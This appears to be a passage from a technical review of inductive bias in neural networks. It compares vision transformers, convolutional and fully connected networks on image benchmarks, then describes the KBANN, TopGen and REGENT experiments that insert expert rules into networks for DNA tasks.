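A transformer relates every part of its input to every other part. A photograph of 224×224 pixels has about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, far too many to compare in every layer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each photograph into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, which reduces the number of pairs to 38,416.

Each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies every patch by the same matrix of weights to get a new list, the patch's embedding. It then adds a position embedding, a second list specific to the patch's place in the image. Position embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them like any other weights. The network computes its final answer from one extra embedding that corresponds to no patch.

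Two kinds of layer then alternate. An attention layer computes three lists for each patch: a query, a key and a value. It takes the inner product of one patch's query with the key of every patch, converts the results into positive shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, the output is

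softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where softmax is the conversion into shares. Even in the first layer, a patch that shows a dog's ear can draw on a patch that shows its tail at the other end of the picture. The other kind of layer is a small fully connected network that processes each patch separately, with the same weights for all of them.

The attention layers therefore have no locality and no built-in information about how the patches are arranged. With 14 patches to a row, patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, but at the start of training the network treats that pair like any other. The network is also not equivariant to shifts, because moving a dog 16 pixels to the right puts it on patches with different position embeddings.

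Vision transformers still have some of convolution's structure. Their first step groups neighbouring pixels into patches and applies the same weights to each patch, which amounts to a convolution whose 16×16 filters move 16 pixels at a time. In the smallest network that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, this step has 589,824 weights, while a fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would have 22.7 billion.

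Training recovered part of the missing structure. Patches that were close together ended up with similar position embeddings, and the similarities followed the rows and columns of the image. Each attention layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, and in the early layers some drew mostly on nearby patches while others drew on the whole image. The short-range ones were less pronounced when a convolutional network had processed the image first, which suggests that they do a similar job to early convolutions. On a quick ImageNet test, removing the position embeddings reduced accuracy from 64.2 to 61.4 percent. Embeddings that encode rows and columns explicitly reached 64.0 percent, no better than the learned ones, so the layout of a 14×14 grid is evidently easy to learn.

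### Where the transformer overtook

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared their networks with slightly modernised ResNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2015. They pretrained on three datasets: ImageNet, a larger version called ImageNet-21k with about 21,000 classes, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection. They then fine-tuned every network by continuing its training on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images for which each network's first choice of label was correct. B, L and H stand for networks with 86, 307 and 632 million weights, and the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels.

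| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million images) | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k (14 million) | Pretrained on JFT-300M (303 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 73.4 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | not trained | 85.1 | 88.0 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the vision transformer ViT-L did worse than the smaller ViT-B with the same patch size, and the ResNets beat all the vision transformers. The larger model did better only with more training images, and it led by three points after pretraining on JFT-300M. With higher-resolution images and a few refinements, ViT-H/14 reached 88.55 percent accuracy on ImageNet. The best ResNet pretrained on the same data reached 87.54 percent and used about four times as much computing time.

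These three datasets differ in their classes and sources as well as their size. To isolate the effect of size, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT-300M and on the full set, using the same settings each time. They scored each network by freezing it and fitting a linear classifier to its outputs on a few labelled ImageNet images per class. ViT-B/32 takes about as much computation to run as ResNet50, one of the smaller ResNets. It did much worse than ResNet50 after training on 9 million images and better after 90 million or more, so the crossover for this pair lies between those sizes. A larger pair, ViT-L/16 and ResNet152x2, followed the same pattern.

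On the full JFT-300M, the transformers also needed two to four times less computing than ResNets to reach the same accuracy. The largest ResNet used 3,306 exaflops (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) to reach 87.2 percent, while ViT-L/16 used 1,567 to reach 87.1 percent. Adding convolution to a transformer helped more at smaller amounts of computing. One hybrid, in which a small ResNet processes the image before the transformer, reached 84.9 percent with 106 exaflops, while the plain ViT-B/16 needed 224 to reach 84.2 percent. At around 1,600 exaflops, the hybrid and plain designs both reached 87.1 percent.

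Dosovitskiy and colleagues summed this up as "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Their experiments left room for doubt, though, because the small-data runs used only basic protection against overfitting (fitting the training images too closely to do well on new ones), the convolutional network used for comparison was a five-year-old design, and the vision transformer itself has a good deal of built-in structure.

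### Better training in place of more images

Within a few months, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, showed that ImageNet alone was enough to train a good vision transformer. They kept the architecture of ViT-B/16 and changed the training. Their network, DeiT-B, reached 81.8 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning at the higher resolution used in the earlier tests raised this to 83.1 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for ViT-B/16. The main training run took 53 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs.

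Most of the new recipe was data augmentation. It distorted images at random, erased parts of them, blended pairs of images and their labels, and put several altered copies of an image in the same training batch. When Touvron and colleagues left out the blending, accuracy before fine-tuning fell from 81.8 to 75.8 percent, and when they left out the repeated copies, it fell to 76.5 percent. Two other omissions made training fail, with accuracy below 5 percent, perhaps because the researchers had not adjusted the remaining settings. The recipe is therefore sensitive to changes, and it still depends on knowledge about images, because a person has to decide which distortions leave the label unchanged.

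The recipe also helps convolutional networks. Touvron and colleagues used a similar procedure to train RegNetY-16GF on the same 1.3 million images. It has 84 million weights, compared with DeiT-B's 86 million, and reached 82.9 percent accuracy, about one percentage point more than the transformer. Better training had closed most of the gap between transformers and convolutional networks on a dataset of this size.

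Touvron and colleagues then used that convolutional network as a teacher for *distillation*, in which a student network learns from another network's predictions as well as from the true labels. They gave the transformer a second extra embedding and trained its output to match the teacher's top prediction for each altered image, while still training the original extra embedding's output to match the true label. The final prediction combines the two outputs. With this method and a longer training schedule, the student reached 85.2 percent, a point above the same-sized transformer that had trained on JFT-300M. The teacher had trained only on ImageNet, so the method used no extra images.

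A student taught by a transformer with 81.8 percent accuracy reached 81.9 percent, while one taught by a small convolutional network with only 80.0 percent accuracy reached 82.7 percent. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of the convolutional network's inductive bias. Consistent with this, the distilled student chose a different label from the convolutional network's on 10.2 percent of images, compared with 13.3 percent for a transformer trained without a teacher. A simpler possible explanation is that any teacher whose errors differ from the student's provides information that a near-copy of the student can't. In both explanations, the gain comes from the teacher's different architecture.

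In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained tens of thousands of vision transformers with 28 combinations of augmentation and regularisation, which here means randomly switching off units or whole layers and shrinking the weights during training. They concluded that the right combination improves a model about as much as training it on ten times more images.

That figure depends on the size of the network. Steiner and colleagues compared 300 passes over ImageNet with 30 passes over ImageNet-21k, which is ten times larger, so every network processed about 390 million images. After fine-tuning, a small transformer with 22 million weights reached 80.7 percent accuracy when pretrained on ImageNet and 80.2 percent when pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The larger ViT-B/16 reached 81.6 and 83.5 percent, and the still larger ViT-L/16 reached 77.2 and 84.5 percent. For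 the largest network, augmentation could not make up for the missing images.

After 300 passes over ImageNet-21k with good settings, ViT-B/16 reached 85.5 percent, more than the 84.2 percent that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had obtained from JFT-300M, which has over 20 times as many images. ViT-L/16 came within a tenth of a point of its JFT-300M result. But with only 30 passes over ImageNet-21k, augmentation and regularisation made all but the largest networks worse. Steiner and colleagues found that reaching a given accuracy took roughly the same amount of computing with more images as with better training on fewer.

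Good training cannot fully make up for a small dataset. On about 3,000 pet photographs, a vision transformer trained from random weights never came near the accuracy of one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, however long it trained. On 30,000 satellite images, training from scratch came close after a long search for a good recipe and a hundred times more computing, but it did not catch up, even though ImageNet contains little that resembles a satellite image. Pretraining on more data also made networks more versatile. With equal computing, networks pretrained on ImageNet and ImageNet-21k scored similarly on ImageNet itself, but those pretrained on the larger set did clearly better on 19 other tasks. People with small datasets are therefore usually better off starting from the learned prior of a downloaded network than training from scratch with a clever recipe.

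### Convolutional networks with the same resources

Stronger convolutional networks also changed the comparison at large scale. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined a decade of design choices into a purely convolutional network that competed with the best vision transformers of the time on several benchmarks. Those transformers had brought back some of convolution's structure, such as processing the image at several scales.

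In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) extended the test to a much larger dataset, JFT-4B, which has about four billion labelled images. They point out that many papers on vision transformers compare them with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet, and that the strongest transformers were also trained with far more computing. They pretrained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, without changing the design, and tuned only simple settings such as the step size and the number of passes through the data.

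Their best network reached 90.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, or 90.4 percent with an extra augmentation during fine-tuning. They estimated that the transformer ViT-g/14 needed 120,000 core-hours to reach 90.2 percent, and that SoViT-400m needed 130,000 to reach 90.3 percent. A larger transformer, ViT-G/14, reached 90.45 percent with 280,000 core-hours. The transformers had been pretrained on a slightly smaller set of three billion images.

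Smith and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes, on budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours. On logarithmic axes, the error on held-out images fell along a straight line as computing grew. A wrong built-in assumption would eventually flatten this line, but it did not flatten within this range. The best NFNet had reached only 86.8 percent accuracy without extra data, which also shows that convolutional networks, like transformers, gain a lot from pretraining.

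Smith and colleagues' result disagrees with the two- to fourfold saving in computing that Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported for transformers, most likely because the earlier comparison used ResNets, a weaker design than NFNets. Hardware also matters, because Smith and colleagues had optimised NFNets for the TPU-v4 and the networks run less well on other chips. They conclude that there is "no strong evidence" that pretrained transformers beat pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison, but add that transformers may still be more practical in some settings, such as when one system has to handle both text and images. The large-scale results give little support to the idea that convolution holds a network back, and fit better with the view that either design works when it has enough images and computing.

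### Fully connected networks on large image sets

A vision transformer splits images into patches and shares weights across them, so its success is weak evidence of how networks without any built-in structure for images would perform. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tested such networks in *Scaling MLPs*, using multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks. They resized every image to 64×64 pixels, flattened it into a list of 12,288 numbers and passed it through up to 12 blocks of fully connected layers, with shortcuts around each block to make training easier.

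Without pretraining, the best of Bachmann and colleagues' networks reached only 75.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, and 31.7 percent on ImageNet. ResNet18, a small convolutional network, reached 93.2 and 69.7 percent, but it received the images at their original resolution. The researchers then pretrained their networks for 800 passes on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k. After fine-tuning, the largest, with 124 million weights, reached 94.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 43.3 percent on ImageNet. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised these scores to 95.5 and 51.5 percent.

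The gain from cropping suggests that these networks lack a built-in way to recognize a pattern wherever it appears. Objects in CIFAR-10 sit in the middle of the picture, so one set of weights can learn to detect them there. Objects in ImageNet can be anywhere, and a fully connected network has to learn each pattern separately at each position. Averaging over crops helps because the object is at least sometimes in a position the network has learned.

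Data augmentation had a similar role during training. A network pretrained on 12 million images without augmentation reached 69.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.4 percent for a network trained with augmentation on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images alone. Augmentation teaches the network that small shifts and mirror images leave the label unchanged, which helped more in this comparison than millions of extra photographs. A random crop also depends on which pixels are neighbours, so augmentation gives the network information about the layout that its wiring lacks.

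Bachmann and colleagues measured how the error on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, fell with the number of pretraining images. The scaling exponent was about −0.35, so ten times as many images cut the removable part of the error to about 45 percent of its previous value, and a tenfold cut would take roughly 700 times as many. They also found that the best way to use ten times the computing budget for these networks was to train on about 4.5 times as many images with 2.2 times as many weights. Earlier work on text transformers had found an even split, about 3.2 times of each. A larger share of the budget should therefore go to data when a network has less built-in structure.

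"Scaling MLPs" concludes that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. Its results support this for small, centred images. On ImageNet, however, its fully connected network was pretrained on about nine times as many images as the ResNet18, and its accuracy was still 18 points lower, even when its predictions were averaged over 100 crops of each test image. Part of that gap comes from the low resolution of the images. All the experiments ran on one graphics processor, so the comparison does not show what a fully connected network could do with billions of images.

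### Learning convolution from the data

A fully connected network can represent any convolution, so training might in principle produce one. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) first measured which part of convolution is most worth learning. He built a deep network with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with a single convolutional layer, both followed by fully connected layers. He also made two other versions of each, one locally connected without weight sharing and one fully connected with about 256 million weights. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes through the training data.

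| Network | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep (eight convolutional layers) | 89.8 | 86.1 | 63.6 |
| Shallow (one convolutional layer) | 87.1 | 85.9 | 78.6 |

Locality added 22 points in the deep network and 7 in the shallow one, while weight sharing added fewer than 4 in either. Training used data augmentation, which probably reduced the benefit of weight sharing, since shifted copies of an image let separate filters learn the same pattern at different positions. Even so, locality looked like the better property to target.

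Ordinary training did not produce it. The fully connected network's filters covered the whole image, although neighbouring weights tended to have similar values. Neyshabur therefore changed the training so that it favoured networks with few non-zero weights. If θ is a weight, each step first applies

θ ← θ − η(gradient + λ sign(θ)),

which pulls every weight towards zero by the same small amount, and then sets θ to exactly zero if its size is below βλ. The first part is a standard method called LASSO. The second part makes it more aggressive, and with β = 50 and λ = 10⁻⁵, for example, it removes every weight smaller than 0.0005.

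The shallow fully connected network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.6 to 85.2 percent, close to the locally connected version's 85.9 percent. Its first layer ended up with fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected layer. Although the network's wiring did not specify which pixels were neighbours, most of each filter's surviving weights lay in one small region. Within that region the filter used scattered pixels rather than all of them, presumably because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information.

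The rotation argument of Li and colleagues does not apply to the penalty, because a rotation changes the sum of the weights' absolute values, although not the sum of their squares. A filter with one weight of 1 has a sum of 1, but if a rotation spreads it evenly over 100 inputs, each weight becomes 0.1 and the sum becomes 10. The penalty thus builds in the assumption that only a few of the original pixels matter to each unit, which is true of photographs but not after a random rotation. Neyshabur's method learned locality from data with the help of this assumption, which is weaker and more general than built-in locality. It did not learn weight sharing. His analysis suggests that sharing helps generalisation only if it follows a simple pattern, so pushing weights towards equal values would not be enough.

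Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, obtained local filters without any penalty, by changing the images. They generated 28×28 images from Gaussian noise in which nearby pixels were correlated, with the same statistics at every position. They then applied a function to each pixel that flattens large values, which gives the images sharp edges. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units distinguished images with short-range correlations from images whose correlations extended twice as far, with more than 98 percent accuracy.

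About half of the network's hidden units ended up with weights concentrated in one small region of the image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured this concentration by dividing the sum of the fourth powers of a unit's weights by the square of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if only one weight is non-zero and 1/784 if all 784 weights are equal. For the concentrated units, the ratio rose sharply during training. Together, their regions covered the image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the concentrated units closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network that had learned the same task.

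Ingrosso and Goldt then repeated the experiment with Gaussian pictures that had the same correlations between every pair of pixels but no sharp edges. The network did almost as well, but its weights formed waves across the whole picture instead of local filters. Local filters therefore depend on patterns that involve more than two pixels at once. Real photographs have such patterns, but the experiment used 40 million training examples for pictures of only 400 pixels. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, each with more than seven times as many numbers, which may explain why ordinary training on it produces so little locality.

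### Turning a convolutional network into a fully connected one

Another way to study what convolution contributes is to start training with it and remove it partway through. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, reaching about 72 percent accuracy. At various points during training, they copied the network into a fully connected one that computed exactly the same function. Most of the copy's weights were zero, and the others repeated the convolutional filters at each position. They then trained each copy for 100 more passes through the data with every weight free to change.

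The copies kept what they had gained from convolution, and their accuracy on new images continued to rise after the switch, whenever it took place. A copy made after about 20 passes through the training data ended up more accurate than the fully trained convolutional network. Copies made near the end of training changed little and stayed about as accurate as that network. An ordinary fully connected network with the same wiring but random starting weights reached only 55 to 57 percent accuracy.

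Even a copy made before any training reached about 62 percent. Its filters were random, so it took from convolution only the arrangement of zeros and repeated values in its starting weights. The rotation proof does not cover such starting weights.

The copies also stayed close to where they started. The weights outside the original windows never made up more than 8 percent of the total size of the weights, compared with about 97 percent in an ordinary fully connected network. Those extra weights were useless alone, but they improved accuracy when combined with the original ones. Once a copy moved beyond a certain distance from the convolutional solutions, its accuracy dropped to that of an ordinary fully connected network.

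Good solutions therefore exist among fully connected networks, and training can improve them further, but it rarely finds them from a random start. In this experiment, convolution helped most early in training, when it led the network to a region with good solutions. This also helps explain why hybrids and distillation could give transformers some of convolution's benefits without fixing it in every layer. Converting networks this way is impractical, since the fully connected copy of even a simple convolutional network can need several orders of magnitude more memory.

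### Small and large datasets in recent work

The assumption of locality does not suit some images. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives the example of a QR code, where knowing that one square is black is little help in predicting the colour of the next. An attention layer can give neighbouring pixels less importance in such an image, which a convolution cannot do. The random patches of Liang and colleagues are a similar case. For ordinary pictures and small datasets, the compact transformers in Walton's dissertation still use a convolutional step to turn the image into patches.

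Networks small enough for a modest laboratory to train show the same need for built-in structure. In *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases*, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021) trained networks of one to six blocks on CIFAR-10 to fill in hidden pixels, without using labels, and then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the objects from the networks' internal outputs. Convolutional networks did best on both tasks. The MLP-Mixer, which uses fully connected layers to mix information between positions, came second, and the transformers were far behind. Cazenavette and Lucey could not separate the effects of the small dataset and the small networks, but think that both contribute.

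In the most extensive recent comparison, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf used a different measure and tested how well more than 600 vision networks predict brain activity. They showed the networks the same images that monkeys or people had seen during eight sets of brain recordings. For each network, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the recorded responses from the network's internal outputs. They then measured the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on held-out data, adjusting for noise in the recordings.

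With few pretraining images, scores depended heavily on the type of network. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled on the visual system, scored high after minimal pretraining, while vision transformers scored lower. The gaps shrank as pretraining grew, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. At the largest scales, networks with very different sizes and training data had similar scores. Adding images improved the scores more than adding weights did.

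This much larger collection of networks shows the same pattern that Dosovitskiy and colleagues found for accuracy, but the gaps may also have narrowed for another reason. Gokce and colleagues fit their results with a curve that levels off at a ceiling, and any two networks near a ceiling will have similar scores. The ceiling is on how well the networks match brain recordings, so two networks with equal scores may still differ in how well they recognise objects.

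## Expert rules written into a network: the KBANN experiments on DNA

Convolution encodes a few facts that hold for almost any photograph. Experts usually know narrower, more detailed things, such as which letters of DNA tend to appear just before a gene. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, described a way to write such knowledge into a network. Their system, KBANN, uses a set of if-then rules to choose a network's wiring and starting weights so that it gives roughly the same answers as the rules, and then trains the network on examples.

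Towell and Shavlik combined the two usual ways of building a classifier, writing rules by hand and learning from examples, in the hope that each would make up for the other's weaknesses. In their view, handwritten rules are seldom complete or correct, and a large set is hard to modify because the rules interact. A program that learns only from examples needs many of them, and even a large collection may contain few of the rare cases.

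### From rules to weights

A KBANN unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold. It then converts the difference, z, into an output between 0 and 1:

output = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A unit's output is 0.5 if the sum equals the threshold, close to 1 if it is well above, and close to 0 if it is well below. The translation turns the facts about an example into input units, intermediate conclusions into hidden units, and the final conclusion into an output unit.

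For the rule "A if B, C and D are true and E is false", unit A receives links from B, C and D with a weight of +4 each, and a link from E with a weight of −4. Its threshold is (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions that must be true, so here it is 2.5 × 4 = 10. When B, C and D are true and E is false, the sum is 12, z is 2 and the output is 0.88. Making E true, or making one of B, C and D false, lowers the sum to 8, so z is −2 and the output is 0.12. Of the sixteen combinations of the four conditions, only the one that satisfies the rule gives an output above one half.

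Towell and Shavlik chose a weight of 4 by trial and error. A weight of 8 would give sharper outputs of 0.98 and 0.02, but units with outputs so close to 1 or 0 are harder to correct in training. With a weight of 4, outputs become less sharp as they pass through several rules. If B, C and D are themselves conclusions of earlier rules and arrive as 0.88 instead of 1, the output of A falls to 0.64. McCulloch and Pitts had already translated logic into threshold units in 1943, and the new idea in KBANN was to train the resulting network.

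Two rules with the same conclusion need extra units. Suppose Y follows if facts 1, 2 and 3 hold, or if facts 4, 5, 6 and 7 hold. If one unit received all seven facts with equal weights, a threshold low enough for the first rule would let any three facts switch the unit on, and 34 of the 35 possible trios satisfy neither rule. Unequal weights do not help. If the weights of facts 1 to 3 add up to more than the threshold, and those of facts 4 to 7 do too, all seven add up to more than twice the threshold. If the facts are then split into one group of 1, 2, 4 and 5 and another of 3, 6 and 7, the weights of at least one group must add up to more than the threshold, although neither group satisfies a rule. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own hidden unit. Each hidden unit connects to Y with weight +4, and Y has a threshold of 2, so either one is enough to switch Y on.

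A direct translation of the rules includes only the facts they mention, and experts leave things out. KBANN therefore adds input units for other facts that an expert considers relevant, and it links every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The added links start with a weight of zero, and KBANN then adds a tiny random number to every weight in the network. The added links have almost no effect on the answers at first, but training can strengthen any that matter. The random numbers keep units with identical weights from receiving identical corrections and remaining copies of each other.

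A translated network starts out confident, even where it is wrong, and this slows learning. With the usual squared error, the correction to an output unit is proportional to

(a − d) × a(1 − a),

where a is the unit's output and d is the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 0. An undecided unit with an output of 0.5 gets a correction of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A unit with an output of 0.99 is much more wrong, but its correction is only about 0.0098, some 13 times smaller. Towell and Shavlik replaced the squared error with *cross-entropy*, a measure for which the correction is proportional to a − d alone. The confidently wrong unit then gets about twice the correction of the undecided one. This change shortened training and improved accuracy on new examples.

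### Two tests on DNA

For both tasks, DNA is a string of the letters A, G, C and T. The first task was to recognise promoters, short stretches just before a gene where the protein that copies the gene attaches. Towell and Shavlik had 53 promoters from simple organisms such as bacteria and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. Each position had four input units, one for each letter, for a total of 228. The main comparison was an ordinary fully connected network with one hidden layer of 23 units, which had to learn more than 5,000 weights from about a hundred examples.

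The biological expert, Michiel Noordewier, compiled the rules from the research literature. According to these rules, a promoter must have the right "conformation" and the right "contact" with the copying protein. Contact requires a known pattern at each of two sites, roughly 35 and 10 letters before the start of the gene. TATAAT is one of four patterns for the nearer site.

The rules recognised none of the 53 promoters because they required too many exact matches at once, but they still contained information about where to look and what to look for. Training can use this information by loosening the rules. For example, the unit for TATAAT has six conditions and a threshold of 22, so a sequence with five of the six letters gives a sum of 20 and an output of 0.12. If training lowers the threshold to 18, the unit accepts any sequence with at least five of the six.

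Towell and Shavlik held back 26 of the 106 sequences for testing and trained on growing subsets of the other 80. They repeated this for eleven random orderings of the data and ten sets of starting weights. With few training sequences, KBANN's error was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. With all 80, the gap was about four points, or about one test sequence. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of the error it reached with all 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50 to get near its final error.

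KBANN also did better on promoters than programs that revise the rules in their original logical form. One of them, FOCL, needed a modification to start from Noordewier's rules, because the rules gave the same answer for every sequence. With 80 training examples, FOCL's error was 14.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for KBANN.

The second task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts stretches out of a gene's message before making a protein. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik had introduced this task a few years earlier in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*. The data set has 3,190 sequences of 60 letters. About a quarter have a junction at the centre where a kept stretch is followed by a discarded one, another quarter have the opposite kind of junction, and the rest have neither. Noordewier's 23 rules classified 61 percent of the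 sequences correctly, mainly because they labelled nearly all of them "neither". They identified only 3 percent of the first kind of junction and 40 percent of the second.

With small training sets, KBANN again had an error about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's, and it needed about a third as many examples to approach its final error. But the ordinary network improved more as the training set grew, and with nearly 2,400 examples, KBANN's error was two points higher.

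Towell and Shavlik suggested two reasons. The splice-junction rules are sparse, so they give the network little to build on. The rules may also keep the network close to the solution they describe, even when a large dataset could support a better one. The second reason seems more important, because sparse rules could explain a small advantage but hardly a disadvantage. The result fits the pattern expected when a built-in assumption is slightly wrong.

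It is uncertain exactly how many training examples the ordinary network needs to overtake KBANN. With 900 examples, KBANN was 1.2 points behind when Towell and Shavlik averaged the errors of all their runs. It was slightly ahead when they counted an example as an error only if most of the runs got it wrong.

### Did the wiring or the weights help?

Towell and Shavlik used the promoter task to find out which part of the translation produced the advantage. They copied the units and links of each KBANN network but replaced the weights and thresholds that came from the rules with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained both versions in 110 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

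The copies learned more slowly than the KBANN networks and made more errors on new sequences. They also made slightly more errors than the ordinary fully connected network, but that difference was not statistically significant. This is not very surprising, because KBANN links every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so without the weights, the wiring specifies little more than the number of layers and the number of units in each. Convolution restricts a network far more. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of d'Ascoli and colleagues, a network that took only the pattern of zeros and repeated values from an untrained convolutional network still beat an ordinary one.

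Towell and Shavlik also tested whether restricting a network to the relevant letters is enough. They gave an ordinary network links only from the inputs that the rules mention, about a quarter of the full number of links. This network did worse than both KBANN and the fully connected network. When they restored a random 5 percent of the missing links, it beat the fully connected network, and it did best with 15 percent restored, but KBANN was still significantly better. The choice of letters explains part of KBANN's advantage. The rest appears to come from information about how the letters combine into patterns. The network needs both the hidden units and their weights to represent those combinations.

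KBANN's ability to loosen rules by degrees was probably important too. In *Connectionist Theory Refinement* (1997), Opitz and Shavlik compared KBANN with EITHER, a program that adds or deletes whole rules and conditions. EITHER had done worse than KBANN on promoters, but its accuracy came closer after its developers extended it to learn rules of the form "at least five of these six letters".

### Wrong rules and missing rules

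Because real experts make mistakes, Towell and Shavlik damaged the promoter rules and compared the resulting networks with the ordinary one. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, and KBANN kept its lead even with one spurious condition for every two original ones. Adding random rules made almost no difference, since a rule that requires four random letters matches only one sequence in 256. Deleting rules was more harmful, and KBANN stayed ahead only while no more than about 10 percent were missing. Reversing conditions did the most damage of any change to individual conditions. With 30 percent of them reversed, KBANN did worse than the ordinary network.

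Training can shrink the weight of an irrelevant condition towards zero, but a reversed condition starts with a weight of −4 when it should be near +4, further from the correct value than a random start. Towell and Shavlik advised experts that "it is better to say too much than too little", but better still to leave out anything "absolutely false".

More data may not make up for a missing rule. Opitz and Shavlik showed this with a small artificial rule set in which two rules led to an intermediate conclusion, b. They built a KBANN network from these rules and then changed the task by adding a third rule, "b if e and g are true and d is false". They trained the network on every possible example of the new task, but it still could not fully learn the correct answers. The network had one hidden unit for each of the two original rules, and because KBANN never adds units during training, it had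 none available for the third.

Opitz and Shavlik (1993) had already pointed out in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that when rules are missing, training can corrupt the correct ones, presumably because the network adjusts them to cover cases they were never meant for.

Their remedy was TopGen, a program that adds units where the network seems to need them. TopGen first trains the KBANN network and counts how often each unit is wrongly on and how often it is wrongly off. If a unit that combines alternatives is wrongly off too often, TopGen gives it a new alternative, a hidden unit with links from all the inputs, which is equivalent to adding a blank rule for training to fill in. If a unit is wrongly on too often, TopGen adds a blank condition instead. It trains each enlarged network, keeps the best and repeats.

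TopGen stopped improving after it had tried 10 to 30 networks, because every network it considered contained the original one. REGENT, described in the 1997 paper, searches more widely by imitating evolution. It starts with 20 variations on the KBANN network, then creates new networks by recombining parts of two existing ones or by adding units as TopGen does. It trains each new network and keeps those that do well on data set aside for this test. When REGENT recombines networks, it tries to keep strongly linked units together, so that whole rules pass from one network to the next.

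Opitz and Shavlik tested all three systems on newer versions of the promoter and splice-junction tasks and on a third task, recognising the sites where a cell begins to build a protein (ribosome binding sites). The table combines error rates (in percent) from *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, measured after TopGen and REGENT had each tried 500 networks. For the last column, REGENT started from random networks and received no rules.

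| Task | Examples | Rules | KBANN | TopGen | REGENT | REGENT without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 936 | 31 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Splice junctions | 1,200 | 23 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Ribosome binding sites | 1,464 | 17 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |

The best ordinary networks had an error of 10.7 percent on ribosome binding sites and between 6.6 and 7.8 percent on the other two tasks. KBANN did better than they did on splice junctions with about 1,100 training examples, although it was slightly behind in the 1994 averages with 900. The two comparisons used different ordinary networks and training lengths, so near the training-set size where the methods perform equally well, which one does better depends on the set-up.

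The last column shows how far computing can replace expert knowledge. On promoters, REGENT did better without any rules than KBANN did with them, so a long search more than made up for the missing knowledge. The search did not make up for it on the other two tasks, and REGENT with the rules was the most accurate system on all three. Trying 500 networks took about four days on a single processor of the time, and a full cross-validation took at least 40 days.

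### What an expert can write down

KBANN's rules cannot contain variables, so an expert cannot write one rule that applies to any position. For example, defining the splice-junction symbol for "C or T" took 120 rules, two for each of the 60 positions. Rules also cannot refer back to themselves, either directly or through other rules. Every condition in every rule gets the same weight of 4, so a biologist cannot record being more sure of one letter in TATAAT than of another.

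In principle, the expert could skip the rules and adjust the weights directly, but a weight has no meaning by itself. In the rule "A if B, C and D are true and E is false", the threshold of 10 makes B, C and D all necessary. If training lowers the threshold to 6 and changes nothing else, C becomes optional, because B and D alone give a sum of 8, but the weight on C is still +4. In a network with thousands of weights, the meaning of each one depends on many others.

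Training makes the problem worse because it changes all the weights at once. The first limitation of KBANN that Towell and Shavlik listed was that its learned concepts are "incomprehensible to humans". They suggested adding a penalty for moving weights away from their original values, which would make the trained network easier to interpret, but they did not use it in their experiments. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) treated extracting readable rules as a separate step after insertion and training. REGENT's networks are even harder to read. On promoters they had 75 hidden units on average, compared with 31 in the original KBANN network, and large parts of the networks Opitz and Shavlik inspected were unused or duplicated other parts.

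### Knowledge injection since KBANN

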